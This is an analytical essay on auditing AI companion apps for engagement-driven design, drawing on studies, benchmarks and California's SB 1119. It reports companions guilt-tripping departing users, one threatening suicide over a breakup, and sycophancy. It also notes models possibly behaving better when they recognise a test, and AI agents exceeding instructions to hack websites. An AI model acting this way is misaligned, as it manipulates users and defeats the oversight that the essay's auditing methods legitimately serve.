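The correct answers to the first two questions are B and C. With "can't tell" as a third option, someone guessing at random has a one-in-nine chance of getting both right. Readers of the weak page should mostly choose "can't tell". If they score as well as the other readers, the questions are too easy.

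A reasonable pass mark would be for at least 85 of the 100 people who read the strong page to get the first two questions right. That would leave little doubt that at least three-quarters of similar readers understand the rule. No more than 10 of the 100 should answer yes to the third question, because a page that leaves readers believing in an unproven benefit does harm even if they understand the rest. The fourth question has no right answer, but if many people think better of Wren because its provider selects for return visits, the provider should rewrite the sentence and test it on new readers.

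These marks are a proposal, and a regulator might choose others. It matters more to fix the marks before the test and publish the result, including any failed drafts. The one-line notice needs a separate test, since most users will see nothing else. Groups who may read the disclosure differently also need separate tests. For example, the provider of an AI tutor should test parents and pupils separately, because a good score among parents could hide that hardly any 12-year-olds understood.

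Passing the test shows that people who are paid to read the disclosure can understand it, but not that users will find it or use Wren differently afterwards. A provider could learn more by showing the disclosure to a random half of new users and comparing the two groups on how many subscribe, how long they stay and how they feel after six months.

### When to write it again

Some events should require a new disclosure straight away:

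- a different measure starts deciding releases, or the order of priority changes
- the provider adds a training signal based on users' ratings or behaviour
- it changes how it makes money, for example by adding advertising
- it opens the product to a new group, such as under-18s
- it switches to another company's model
- a study contradicts the published results
- the product gets a new owner

If none of these happens, an annual update with new figures is enough. A routine release under the same rule needs only an entry in the technical file. Users need an alert only when their one-line notice would change, because they would soon learn to dismiss more frequent alerts. The provider should compare each change with the last version that users saw. If it compared only with the previous month, it could raise Wren's 5% limit by half a point at a time without ever announcing it.

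The sale of Character.AI shows why a new owner belongs on the list. The company filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026 (*Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million*, Reuters report on KSL). On December 2 it named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for its brand, apps and AI models. The company values the bid at over $32 million in cash and other consideration. *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (The News International, 2026) puts the cash portion at $24.7 million. The court still has to approve the sale, with a hearing scheduled for December 7 and 8, and the company expects to complete it around December 31.

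Constantin reports that 42 attorneys general objected in November to the sale, which then covered more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million belonging to minors. The states warned that the old privacy policy would not bind the new owner, who could also refuse users' requests to erase their chats. The company has since excluded under-18 accounts from the sale. It says that it is not selling to a data buyer, that user information moves with the platform so that people can keep their characters and chat histories, and that the buyer is committed to the same safety and privacy standards.

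The dispute is about privacy, but a promise about objectives would be at least as fragile. Suppose Character.AI had published a page like Wren's, with a limit on how many users find it hard to stop. The new owner could drop that limit the day after the sale, while the app, the character and its memories stayed the same. Users would have no way of noticing until a later version seemed harder to leave.

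The old disclosure should therefore expire when the sale closes. The buyer would have to publish its own disclosure before it releases a new version or changes a notification rule, and show users the old and new one-line notices together. Sellers could also use the contract to require the buyer to keep the existing release rule for a fixed period, such as a year, to give users time to decide whether to stay. The People-First model bill would go further on data by banning the sale of chat logs, and its exceptions don't mention bankruptcy or the sale of a business.

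Users also need to be told about a sale in plain language. Character.AI announced the auction publicly in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), but the post reproduces a court notice about a "stalking horse transaction agreement" and bidding procedures. Its listed reading time on the company's blog is nine minutes.

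## Checking a provider's claim from outside

The provider of Wren, the invented companion app in the last section, says it doesn't reward replies for keeping a conversation going. Outsiders can't see what the provider rewards, but anyone with an account can say goodbye to Wren several hundred times and count how often it tries to stop them. A journalist, school or regulator can run this kind of test without the provider's help, because it uses only what any user can see and type. Researchers who tested real companion apps this way found plenty of behaviour that would embarrass a provider claiming to put wellbeing first, but it is much harder to infer from that behaviour what an app was optimised for.

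### Turning a claim into a test

The claim "Wren respects your time" is too vague to test. A tester could replace it with "When a user says they are leaving, Wren's next reply doesn't discourage them from going", but would then have to define discouragement. De Freitas and colleagues used six categories in their audit of farewells: suggesting that the user is leaving too soon, hinting at something they will miss, claiming to be hurt, pressing them for an answer, ignoring the goodbye, and talking as if the user needed permission to go.

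"Good luck tomorrow, and tell me how it goes" doesn't clearly fit any of these. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader category, "engagement hooks", which covers any tactic that encourages return visits beyond what the user asked for and might well include this message. Two honest testers could therefore publish very different rates for the same app, so each should write down a rule for what counts, with borderline examples, before reading any replies.

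Checking a claim about the whole product requires a wider search. In *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, a Center for Democracy & Technology report, Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) list 37 dark patterns in five areas: exploiting data and memory, misleading users about the chatbot, prolonging use, faking emotional connection and pushing purchases. They adapted the list from research on other technologies, and their chatbot examples are only illustrations. The list is a good checklist, but it doesn't show how common the patterns are.

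The tester then writes personas, which are descriptions of users for a person or another language model to play. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) used four adult personas, including a student who wants help with an assignment and a recently widowed retiree making small talk. In most of the conversations, the simulated user grew steadily more attached to the chatbot, relied on it more, or treated it more like a person. In a control set, the same four personas did none of this. Without the control set, a chatbot that gushes at everybody would seem to be responding to the user's attachment. For Pip, the homework assistant, an obvious persona is a 12-year-old who has finished her fractions and says so.

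Some testers make their personas pushy, which affects what the results mean. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), which tests for sycophancy, used two drafts of each scenario. If only one draft made a trial model fail, that draft was kept. This makes the test sensitive, but its failure rates don't show how often ordinary users encounter sycophancy.

Test conversations also have to be long enough for problems to appear. In the same test, 94% of the sycophantic failures came after the chatbot's first reply. *CompanionSafe* (2026) compared four conversation lengths, from one turn to seven, with 1,300 generated dialogues at each length. It also hid the test from the companion by giving it only its character description, the conversation so far and a standard cue to reply.

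The tester should repeat each conversation, because a chatbot can answer the same message differently each time. Most conversations should start from a new account, so that the app's memory of one doesn't affect the next. But memory and notifications are part of the product, so the tester should also keep some accounts for weeks, stop using them for a while, and record what the app sends.

The people who code the replies shouldn't know which app wrote them. The tester can remove names, mix Wren's replies with those of another app, and give the pile to two coders who work separately. When the behaviour is rare, the percentage of replies on which they agree is misleading. Two coders who each flag 5% of replies at random will agree 90.5% of the time, nearly always because neither flagged anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

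kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Coders who agree on 97% of replies would score (0.97 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905) = 0.68, which is decent but far from perfect.

Most large tests save money by using a language model to score replies, and the choice of model can change the conclusions. Singh and colleagues had two models score every reply from 0, for keeping a boundary, to 3, for actively encouraging the user's attachment. One gave a 0 to 52% of replies and the other to only 9%. The two models ranked the eight chatbots almost identically. But the researchers also tested whether each of three kinds of pressure had made each chatbot's replies worse, and the two sets of scores led to opposite conclusions in 10 of the 24 cases. Testers who rely on a model should also have people score a sample of replies, and publish how often the people and the model agreed.

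### How many conversations are enough

Suppose Wren discourages 10% of users who say goodbye and a rival app discourages 5%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of conversations needed with each app is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.95) ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting the difference. The second bracket reflects how much the two rates vary by luck. With 100 conversations per app, the tester would miss the difference nearly three times in four. Bigger differences take far fewer conversations to detect, and about 80 per app would be enough to tell 40% from 20%.

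A clean result is weaker evidence than it looks. If Wren discouraged 1% of departing users, the chance of seeing no case in 300 conversations would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A tester who finds no cases of a behaviour in 300 conversations still can't rule out a rate of 1%, which would mean 10,000 cases in a million conversations. As a rule of thumb, the highest plausible rate after n conversations with no cases is 3 ÷ n. A provider that promises fewer than one case in 1,000 conversations would need about 3,000 conversations with no cases to support the promise.

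These calculations assume that each conversation is an independent sample. On a platform where users write the characters, 200 conversations with five characters mostly show how those five behave. The tester should spread the conversations over many characters and accounts, and publish the dates, app versions and settings along with the margin of error.

### Saying goodbye to companion apps

De Freitas and colleagues tested how six companion apps reply when a user says goodbye, collecting 200 replies from each. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges and then sent a goodbye from a fixed list, such as "I think I'll log off now." Two of the researchers coded the replies and agreed almost perfectly, though people who design a study may share expectations about its results. The 95% intervals below are calculated from the study's counts.

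| App | Manipulative replies out of 200 | Rate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59% | 52% to 66% |
| Talkie | 114 | 57% | 50% to 64% |
| Replika | 62 | 31% | 25% to 38% |
| Character.AI | 53 | 26.5% | 21% to 33% |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% | 9% to 19% |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% | Up to 1.5% |

The average for the first five apps was 37.4%. The study included Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, as a contrast. Chance can't explain the gap between PolyBuzz and Chai, but it could easily explain the one between Replika and Character.AI, so this evidence doesn't support ranking those two.

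These are rates per goodbye, and most conversations don't include one. Users said goodbye in 11.5% of a separate set of real conversations with Flourish. If that were typical, a rate of 37% would affect about 4% of all conversations. People who exchanged more messages were more likely to say goodbye, so heavy users would see these replies more often.

The team then tested whether such replies keep users chatting. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, sent a farewell and received one of six replies. Those who received a neutral goodbye sent 0.23 further messages on average and stayed for 16 seconds. Those who received "before you go, I want to say one more thing" sent 3.60 and stayed for 98 seconds. The paper's figure of an increase of up to 14 times comes from this comparison, but the gain was only about three short messages and 82 seconds. The four other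 manipulative replies had smaller effects. Curiosity and anger, but not enjoyment, helped to explain why people kept typing. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that had continued after a manipulative reply, and in three-quarters of them the user had repeated that they were leaving.

In a later experiment, people who saw the "one more thing" reply were no more inclined to quit the app or criticise it than people who saw a neutral one, though possessive replies did put people off. A regulator who waits for complaints may therefore never hear about the tactic that held people longest. All of these experiments used paid participants and a single encounter, so they don't show how people respond when a companion does this every night.

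### Looking beyond the replies

In *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort et al., 2026), a team led from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin tested five whole apps: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. For each app, a researcher followed a script on a factory-reset phone, signing up, exploring the free features, subscribing and cancelling. The researcher also left the app unused for 4 hours and for 25 hours to see what notifications it sent. Two people annotated each recording made after the sign-up stage, then compared their annotations.

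They counted 276 dark patterns:

- 87 involved unclear, missing or false information, such as claims that a character has "infinite" memory
- 100 involved the way the app presented choices, such as a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny X
- 89 fitted neither group, and many of these were pop-up adverts

They also recorded 171 instances of anthropomorphism, in which the app presented a character as having feelings, a body or a past. At least 67 of these were in the interface rather than in the chatbot's messages. Replika, for example, has a diary of what the character supposedly did while the user was away.

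These are raw counts, and an app with more screens gives annotators more places to find patterns, so a higher total doesn't prove that an app is worse. Annotators disagreed on 12% of the patterns in the third group, often over whether an ordinary sales technique had become manipulative. The findings describe the apps as they were in November 2025.

Interface features can be better evidence of a provider's objective than anything its chatbot writes. Replika, Linky and Paradot give users in-app currency the first time they open the app each day. A company has to choose to reward daily visits, whereas a clingy message may be an unintended result of training. A provider with such a scheme would struggle to defend the claim that it doesn't pursue engagement, though the scheme doesn't show how it trained its model.

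Walk-throughs are too short to show what a companion does after months. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. Thirteen of them also shared parts of their chats. The companions coaxed people into further conversation, said they needed looking after and escalated the relationship unprompted. One threatened suicide when its user suggested breaking up. The researchers recruited partly through online communities and asked for memorable moments, so the study can't show how common such behaviour is. Testers could still try suggesting a breakup themselves, but they would need to use an account long enough to establish a relationship first.

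Logs from real users can also cover long periods. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that conversations went on more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. Romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed in the conversation may have been more likely to bring it up.

### What current benchmarks measure

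A benchmark puts many models through the same test. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes the largest one here, which covers more than 800 helpful and harmful behaviours in 48,540 simulated conversations. The table compares it with the three benchmarks already mentioned that report scores for several models.

| Benchmark | What it measures | Best result | Worst result |
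|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, 26 models | Share of checks failed, covering flattery, engagement hooks and seven other behaviours | 13.8% (Grok 4.7) | 67.3% (Grok 3) |
| Pulipaka and colleagues, 8 models | Share of conversations with a sycophantic failure | 26.2% (Grok 4.6) | 64.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| Singh and colleagues, 8 models | Average encouragement of attachment, from 0 to 3 | 0.14 (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 0.99 (an older, fast version of Grok) |
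| MIT Media Lab, 10 models | Share of tests in which models avoided a harmful behaviour | No overall ranking | 53.1% on average |

Grok appears at both ends of the table. Singh and colleagues tested models that were free to use in April 2026, while Grok 4.7 came out in September. A score applies only to the version tested and can be out of date within months.

A model with a good sycophancy score can also have other faults. Pulipaka and colleagues checked whether models acknowledged what users had said about their feelings. Grok 4.6, the least sycophantic model, failed in 26.4% of those conversations, while none of the other seven failed in more than 5.5%. A provider that chose a companion on the sycophancy score alone would therefore have picked the model that most often failed to acknowledge users' feelings.

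Percentages depend heavily on what the researchers count. Grok 4.7 failed 13.8% of the individual checks, but it failed at least one check on 32.2% of the messages it answered. MIT Media Lab reports that models avoided soliciting continued engagement only 1.7% of the time in emotional conversations. The benchmark tests each behaviour in six conversations per model, so across ten models 1.7% corresponds to one conversation in 60. This is good evidence that soliciting engagement is widespread under pressure, but six conversations per model are far too few to compare one model with another.

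Benchmarks usually test a model rather than the companion or tutor built on it, which is the main problem for anyone checking such a product. When Pulipaka and colleagues added a system prompt telling Gemini 3.8 Flash to put accuracy first, its sycophancy rate fell from 64.4% to 7.4%. Instructions can also do harm. Digital Watch's *AI models face new test on safeguarding human well-being* reports that HumaneBench tested 15 models in 800 situations, and two-thirds of them turned harmful when told to disregard wellbeing. A provider that advertises its supplier's good score has therefore shown little about its own app. Testers can instead run simulated users against the app itself, as researchers did with Replika for *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026).

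### Two objectives, the same replies

The AI companions Robin and Jay and the numbers in this table are invented. Robin's provider trains it to choose the reply that a panel of psychologists would rate as best for the user, while Jay's provider trains it to choose the one that makes the user most likely to be active a month later.

| Situation | Possible reply | Benefit to user | Chance user is active in a month |
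|---|---|---|---|
| First evening, user says goodnight | "Sleep well" | 0.8 | 62% |
| | "You're leaving already?" | 0.3 | 55% |
| Day 40, user has joined a choir and will be around less | "That sounds lovely. Enjoy it" | 0.9 | 40% |
| | "I'll miss our Tuesdays. Could we do Wednesdays?" | 0.4 | 60% |

On the first evening, both companions say "Sleep well". Robin says it because it is better for the user, and Jay says it because clingy replies drive people away. A tester could run 430 such conversations with each companion, or 43,000, and find no difference, because both behave the same way in that situation. Their behaviour differs only on day 40, when Robin encourages the user to enjoy the choir and Jay asks the user to keep Wednesdays for it.

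Chai may be a real example of this. It had the lowest rate of manipulative farewells among the five mainstream apps, yet it had also experimented with choosing the replies most likely to keep users talking. The experiment was about two years before the audit, so Chai may have changed its methods since. Even so, someone judging the apps' objectives by their farewells would probably have guessed that Chai cared least about engagement.

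A tester can improve the odds by testing situations where the user's interests and the provider's are likely to conflict. The simulated user could make a new friend, finish the course the tutor was helping with, ask whether she is using the app too much, or try to cancel. If Jay gives her a reason to stay each time, the tester learns much more than from several hundred goodnights.

### What an outside tester can't see

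A clear pattern in an app's replies isn't enough to identify its cause, and De Freitas and colleagues leave open what produced the manipulative farewells. A single app can't establish that a wellness app's purpose shapes its behaviour, though they treat the absence of such farewells in Flourish as support for that idea. Flourish may simply use a different model. Finding the reason would require the provider's records. Learning what months of use do to people requires following real users, because the app's replies can't show it.

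When a chatbot adapts to each user, it can behave in ways that only the affected users see, as the therapy chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained did. If a real companion behaved badly with only 2% of its users, a tester with 30 personas drawn at random from its users would have a 55% chance of missing every affected user (0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55). Writing personas for vulnerable users helps only if the tester correctly guesses which vulnerability leads to the bad behaviour.

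A/B tests cause a similar problem. Suppose Wren's provider is testing clingier farewells on 5% of accounts. A tester who runs all 430 conversations from one account will almost certainly see only the ordinary version. If that account is in the experimental group, the tester would report a serious problem that affects few users. With 60 accounts, the tester would have about a 95% chance of including at least one from the experimental group, but might still dismiss a handful of odd conversations as noise.

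Providers can also change a product without telling anyone. An audit that ended in mid-April 2025 would have missed the sycophantic GPT-4o update that OpenAI released later that month. A tester can send a small, fixed set of messages every day and look for sudden shifts in the answers. This will catch a large change in tone, but not a new notification rule that applies only after a user has been away for a week.

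The hardest problem is that a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Singh and colleagues saw no sign in the replies that any model suspected it was talking to another AI, but a model could suspect this without saying so. Simulated users can be easy to spot, especially if hundreds of new accounts send the same few farewells in perfect English. MIT Media Lab adds typing errors to its simulated messages to make them more realistic.

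Developers can also train on a benchmark's questions once they are public. Huang and colleagues guarded against this by keeping 229 longer conversations secret. Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra, both released after the public questions, had the two lowest failure rates on the secret set too, so their good scores probably don't come from memorised answers. But a model might still recognise a secret question as a test. The best check is to compare simulated conversations with chats that real users donate. If Wren says goodbye politely to every tester but tries to stop real users from leaving, the tester should rely on the donated chats.

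## Checking a provider's claim with access to its records

Hundreds of test conversations can show that a companion tries to keep people talking when they say goodbye, but not whether its provider selected it for that behaviour. Finding out requires access to the provider's training records, experiments, internal measures or staff, which few outsiders have. California will require some providers to open records to auditors by 2029, but only to check child safety. Regulators, courts, researchers and whistleblowers occasionally see more.

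### What to request

A provider can write its disclosure from the inventory of records described earlier. But an auditor has to allow for gaps in those records and for notes written with an audit in mind, and so needs to check each record against another.

| Request | What it can show | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Reward specifications for every training run, with weights | Whether engagement signals entered training, and how much they counted | Code and logs from the run, since engineers may have changed the plan |
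| Instructions to raters, with a sample of ratings | What "the better reply" meant | A few hundred pairs of replies that the auditor's own raters judge by the same instructions |
| Results of every A/B test, including those that stopped early | What the provider knew about each version when it chose | The list of experiments that the testing software creates automatically |
| Launch decisions, with notes and the names of those who approved them | Which measure won when two disagreed | Messages that staff sent before the decision |
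| Team targets and bonus criteria | What employees gain by increasing | Slides from quarterly reviews |
| Complaints, cancellations and refund requests | Harm that the provider's measures missed | App-store reviews from the same months |
| System prompts, with every past version | When an instruction appeared | Results of any test that ended just before the edit |

Suppose the instruction "End each reply with a question" first appears in a tutor's prompt on March 3, and the product team explains that questions make pupils think. The testing software shows that on March 1 the team had finished a test in which the same instruction lengthened sessions by 9%. Nobody had tested its effect on learning. The team may still be sincere, but the auditor has good reason to doubt the explanation.

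Complaints are the weakest item on the list, because users may not object to tactics that work on them, as De Freitas and colleagues found.

The auditor should also choose which launches to examine. If the provider picks ten good examples, even complete records for those ten will mislead the auditor.

### A constructed example with 40 launch decisions

A hypothetical AI companion provider promises to "put wellbeing first". Over three years, it has decided 40 times whether to replace its current version with a new one. Before each decision, it tested the two versions against each other, measured return visits and surveyed users about their wellbeing.

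In 28 of the decisions, both measures moved in the same direction. These tell the auditor nothing about priorities, because a provider that cared only about return visits would have made the same choices as one that cared only about wellbeing. The other 12 were conflicts:

| Effect of the new version | Released | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| More return visits, lower wellbeing | 7 | 1 |
| Fewer return visits, higher wellbeing | 2 | 2 |

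In nine of the 12 conflicts, the provider chose return visits over what was better for its users. These were the seven releases in the top row and the two rejections in the bottom row. An auditor who looked only at released versions would have missed the two rejections.

In nine of the 12 launch decisions where user wellbeing conflicted with return visits, the provider chose return visits. This record is stronger evidence of its priorities than its mission statement, which it could also have published if it had chosen wellbeing all 12 times. But the record doesn't prove that return visits always come first. If the provider had settled each conflict by tossing a coin, there would have been about a 7% chance of return visits winning at least nine.

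The size of each effect may reveal the rule the provider actually follows. Suppose wellbeing changed by less than 0.05 standard deviations in all nine cases where the provider favoured return visits, and by more than that in the three where it favoured wellbeing. The provider then seems to favour return visits unless the effect on wellbeing is large enough. It could defend and disclose that rule, but couldn't accurately describe it as "wellbeing first".

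Small losses can also accumulate under such a rule. If the seven harmful releases each lowered wellbeing by 0.03 standard deviations and the two beneficial ones each raised it by 0.06, users would end up 0.09 standard deviations worse off, even though no single release crossed the limit.

### How the records could mislead

The provider could leave some launches out of the log. If it filed five of the nine decisions that favoured return visits as "performance fixes", the auditor would see four conflicts decided in favour of return visits and three in favour of wellbeing, which looks roughly balanced. Testing software usually numbers experiments in order, so the auditor can ask about missing numbers. An outside tester who sends the app the same messages every day may also have noticed a change on a date with no logged launch.

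A provider can also unintentionally hide conflicts by stopping a test before the wellbeing survey goes out. The auditor needs to know how many candidates the provider chose from for each launch, as the earlier example of 20 versions showed. A log with one line per launch doesn't include this number.

A weak measure of wellbeing is harder to detect, because the records can be complete and accurate. Suppose the survey asks only "Did you enjoy today's chat?" People who enjoy a chat tend to come back, so the answers will usually match return visits, and the 12 conflicts might shrink to two. The auditor could wrongly conclude that the interests of the company and its users almost never diverge, when such a close match may mean that the survey is just another measure of engagement.

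Even a good questionnaire can fail if too few people answer it. If 200 users of each version reply, the difference between the two averages has a standard error (its typical size from chance alone) of:

√(2 ÷ 200) = 0.10 standard deviations

With only a few hundred replies per version, a version that lowered wellbeing by 0.03 would appear to raise it 38% of the time, and if it also raised return visits, the log would show no conflict between the two. With 20,000 replies per version, this error would almost never happen. The auditor should therefore ask how many replies are behind each wellbeing figure. If a launch had only a few hundred, the auditor should assume the provider didn't know whether the new version raised or lowered wellbeing.

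### What California's SB 1119 requires

Governor Newsom signed SB 1119 on September 10, 2026, as Chapter 190 of that year's laws. It is also called Adam's Law, for a teenager who died by suicide after consulting ChatGPT (Forlini, 2026, *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*). The chaptered text (GovBuddy, 2026, *SB 1119*) covers anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to a user in California. It keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot and exempts colleges and employers that offer these chatbots only for education or work.

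*Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that operators have to determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. Most of the other duties apply only to operators that allow users under 18. An adults-only app like Wren would have to publish how it checks ages, but wouldn't need an audit. Pip, the homework assistant, would probably be covered, because the exemption for colleges doesn't extend to schools.

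The rules on conduct start on July 1, 2027. Several concern engagement:

- By default, a child can chat for no more than an hour at a time and two hours a day, and gets no push notifications. Only a parent can change this.
- The companion also can't by default use earlier conversations in later ones, though there is some leeway for 16- and 17-year-olds.
- Operators must take reasonable measures to stop the companion from discouraging breaks or suggesting that the child needs to return frequently.
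- The same duty covers claims to have emotions, disproportionate flattery, encouraging a child to rely on the companion for emotional support, and presenting purchases as necessary to keep the relationship going.

All of these restrict what the companion does, not how its operator chooses between versions. Pip's provider could still release whichever version most pupils return to within a week, as long as it kept to the limits. The closest thing to a rule on that choice is a privacy clause, which lets operators use a child's personal information only for a few necessary purposes, such as providing or maintaining the service. A lawyer could argue that tuning Pip for return visits isn't necessary to provide it. The company would probably reply that measuring use is part of maintaining a product, and no court has yet had to decide.

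SB 1119 also seems to open a temporary gap. It deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors, including the break reminder every three hours. The deletion has no delayed start date, so it should take effect on January 1, 2027, six months before the replacement rules.

From July 2027, an operator must also complete a risk assessment before it offers a new or substantially modified companion. The operator must summarise any tests for each "covered harm", describe the methods, and justify relying only on public benchmarks if it did so. It must then reduce the risks it found and document how. An A/B test makes a version available to users, so the duty arguably covers versions that the provider later rejects, which would give an auditor useful records. But psychological harm counts only if it is severe and reasonably foreseeable, so a version of Pip that reduced pupils' sleep by twenty minutes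 a night might never appear in the assessment.

### Who audits, and who sees the result

The first independent audit is due by January 1, 2029, or before a companion's public release if that is later. Further audits are due every two years, and before any substantial change that, by the operator's own assessment, would increase the risk to children. Operators with under $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. The exemption probably covers most specialist companion companies, even though companion chatbots did badly in the crisis test described earlier.

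The auditor is entitled to all documents reasonably necessary for the audit, and reports on whether the operator has set up and followed policies to comply with the law. Because the law doesn't restrict how operators choose which version to release, the auditor doesn't have to report on that choice. An auditor could still ask for A/B test results to check a particular duty. For example, if a released version had told children to come back soon, the auditor could reasonably check whether the operator knew that when it approved the launch.

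SB 1119 probably won't require the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury, although the legislature's digest describes that requirement. The bill contains two versions of the audit section. Only one has the perjury clause, and it takes effect only if AB 1405 hasn't become law by January 1, 2027. Newsom signed AB 1405 the day before he signed SB 1119. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the auditor instead signs and dates a statement that the audit followed that law's requirements.

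AB 1405 adds that auditors can't evaluate their own work and that their reports must describe any important gaps in the evidence or access they had. Auditors will have to register with the state from January 1, 2029, which is also the deadline for the first audits. An audit finished in 2028 might therefore avoid the detailed independence rules in both laws, leaving only SB 1119's general requirement that the auditor be an independent third party.

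The operator keeps the full report and sends the attorney general a summary within 30 business days of receiving it. A company officer attests that the summary is accurate, but not under penalty of perjury. The attorney general may obtain the full report "for cause", a phrase the law doesn't define, and the operator can redact trade secrets and private information if it explains why. The report stays confidential, but the attorney general can use it in enforcement. Penalties are up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one.

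### How public reporting shrank

The public would have learned much more under earlier drafts. This table uses the versions collected by CalMatters (2026) and dates from LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026).

| Draft | Audits | What the public would get | What researchers would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 25 to June 25 | Every year | A yearly report by the attorney general, summarising each audit and giving compliance rates and common failings | Anonymised audit data, and individual reports in confidence |
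| August 17 | Every two years | Each auditor's report, with redactions, on the operator's website | The same |
| August 28 and final law | Every two years, with the first due by 2029 | The operator's high-level summary | Nothing |

The August 17 draft was in one way the most open, because a parent could have read an auditor's findings about a particular product. Eleven days later, the legislature replaced the auditor's report with a summary from the audited company.

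Cost may explain why the attorney general's report was cut. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) predicted "major costs annually" for producing it. But cost to the state doesn't easily explain the second cut, because operators would have posted the reports themselves. Industry groups had opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it, although the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) also called it an important step in the right direction. Forlini describes OpenAI's part in the negotiations, but none of these sources shows who asked for the summary.

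The bill also lost two provisions that directly concerned objectives. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), the June draft defined sycophancy as validation with the "primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement". To check for that, an auditor would have needed to know what the operator was trying to increase. The final rule against disproportionate flattery is easier to apply because anyone can check a transcript for it, but it gives auditors less reason to examine the launch records. The June draft also required risk assessments to consider "empirical data from actual use", but the final law doesn't.

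From July 2027, the public will be able to read each operator's child safety policy, including a high-level account of how it tries to prevent harm. Audit summaries from the largest companies will follow. Parents might read in a summary, accurately, that a company has a policy against excessive flattery and follows it. They won't see the risk assessment or the auditor's full report, or learn whether the company chose its last release based on how often users came back. Adults who use companions will learn almost nothing about how those products treat them.

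### Other routes to inside information

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the company behind Character.AI, to explain how they make money from engagement with their companions and how they test for harm. It used a power to study whole industries, so it didn't need to suspect anyone of breaking the law. But the answers go to the agency, which decides whether to publish a report. The FTC's similar study of social media and video services took from December 2020 to September 2024, and at that pace any findings on companions would appear in mid-2029.

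The FTC's later investigation has a different focus. *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (Associated Press, 2026) reported on September 30 that the agency had confirmed the investigation, after companies disclosed that AI agents had gone beyond their instructions and hacked external websites. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each on October 14. The demands cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, and the FTC also plans to make executives testify. Curi doesn't list engagement among the subjects, but if the marketing materials include promises about wellbeing, investigators could ask executives under oath what those promises were based on.

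The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from very large platforms and search engines to study risks to society. A regulator vets each request, and the European Commission's rules mention A/B test results among the data researchers might request. This route is best suited to finding out how selection affects wellbeing, because researchers can design the study themselves. But it covers only services that the Commission has designated, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so Wren, with 400,000, is not covered.

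Lawsuits can reveal more about a single company. In discovery, the stage before a trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. The parents of Adam Raine, the teenager after whom California named its law, sued OpenAI in August 2025 and later alleged that the company had weakened safeguards to increase engagement. Launch notes and usage targets are clearly relevant to that allegation. The states that sued OpenAI on October 14, the same day as the FTC's demands, can seek similar records.

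The public may see little of what discovery produces. Courts often let companies keep documents confidential before trial, and a settlement can mean that nobody presents them in court. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several families' cases, including one that Megan Garcia brought after her son died by suicide. Character.AI's bankruptcy is another obstacle, because bankruptcy pauses most private suits against a company, though not a state's enforcement of its consumer laws. Discovery also comes only after someone has suffered a harm serious enough to sue over, so it is a poor way to learn about a companion that makes many users' lives slightly worse.

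Whistleblowers can reveal an objective that nobody thought to ask about. The documents Frances Haugen took from Facebook in 2021 showed that its ranking once counted an emoji reaction as five likes. Much of what the public knows about OpenAI's HH version comes from employees who spoke to The New York Times. Their accounts can be partial, so a reporter or regulator should look for documents that confirm them.

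Legal protection for whistleblowers is incomplete. AB 1405 protects an auditor's employees who report the auditor's misconduct, but not a provider's employees who report the provider. California's general whistleblower law protects workers who tell the authorities about suspected violations of law, but it is usually legal to choose which version of a product to release based on how often users return. A disclosure duty would help because the company would have to state publicly how it chooses what to release, and an employee who knew the statement was false could report a possible violation.

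### Independence, privacy and trade secrets

Under SB 1119, the operator chooses and pays its auditor, who may hope to be hired again in two years. AB 1405 bars individual auditors from seeking a job with the company during an audit. An earlier draft would also have made them wait 12 months afterwards, and restoring that wait would help. A stronger remedy is for the state to assign auditors from its registry at random and pay them from a fund that all providers pay into. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this with pollution audits in Gujarat, India, in an experiment published in 2013 that also included spot checks on the auditors' work. Auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. Auditors of software companies have much the same incentive to please the client.

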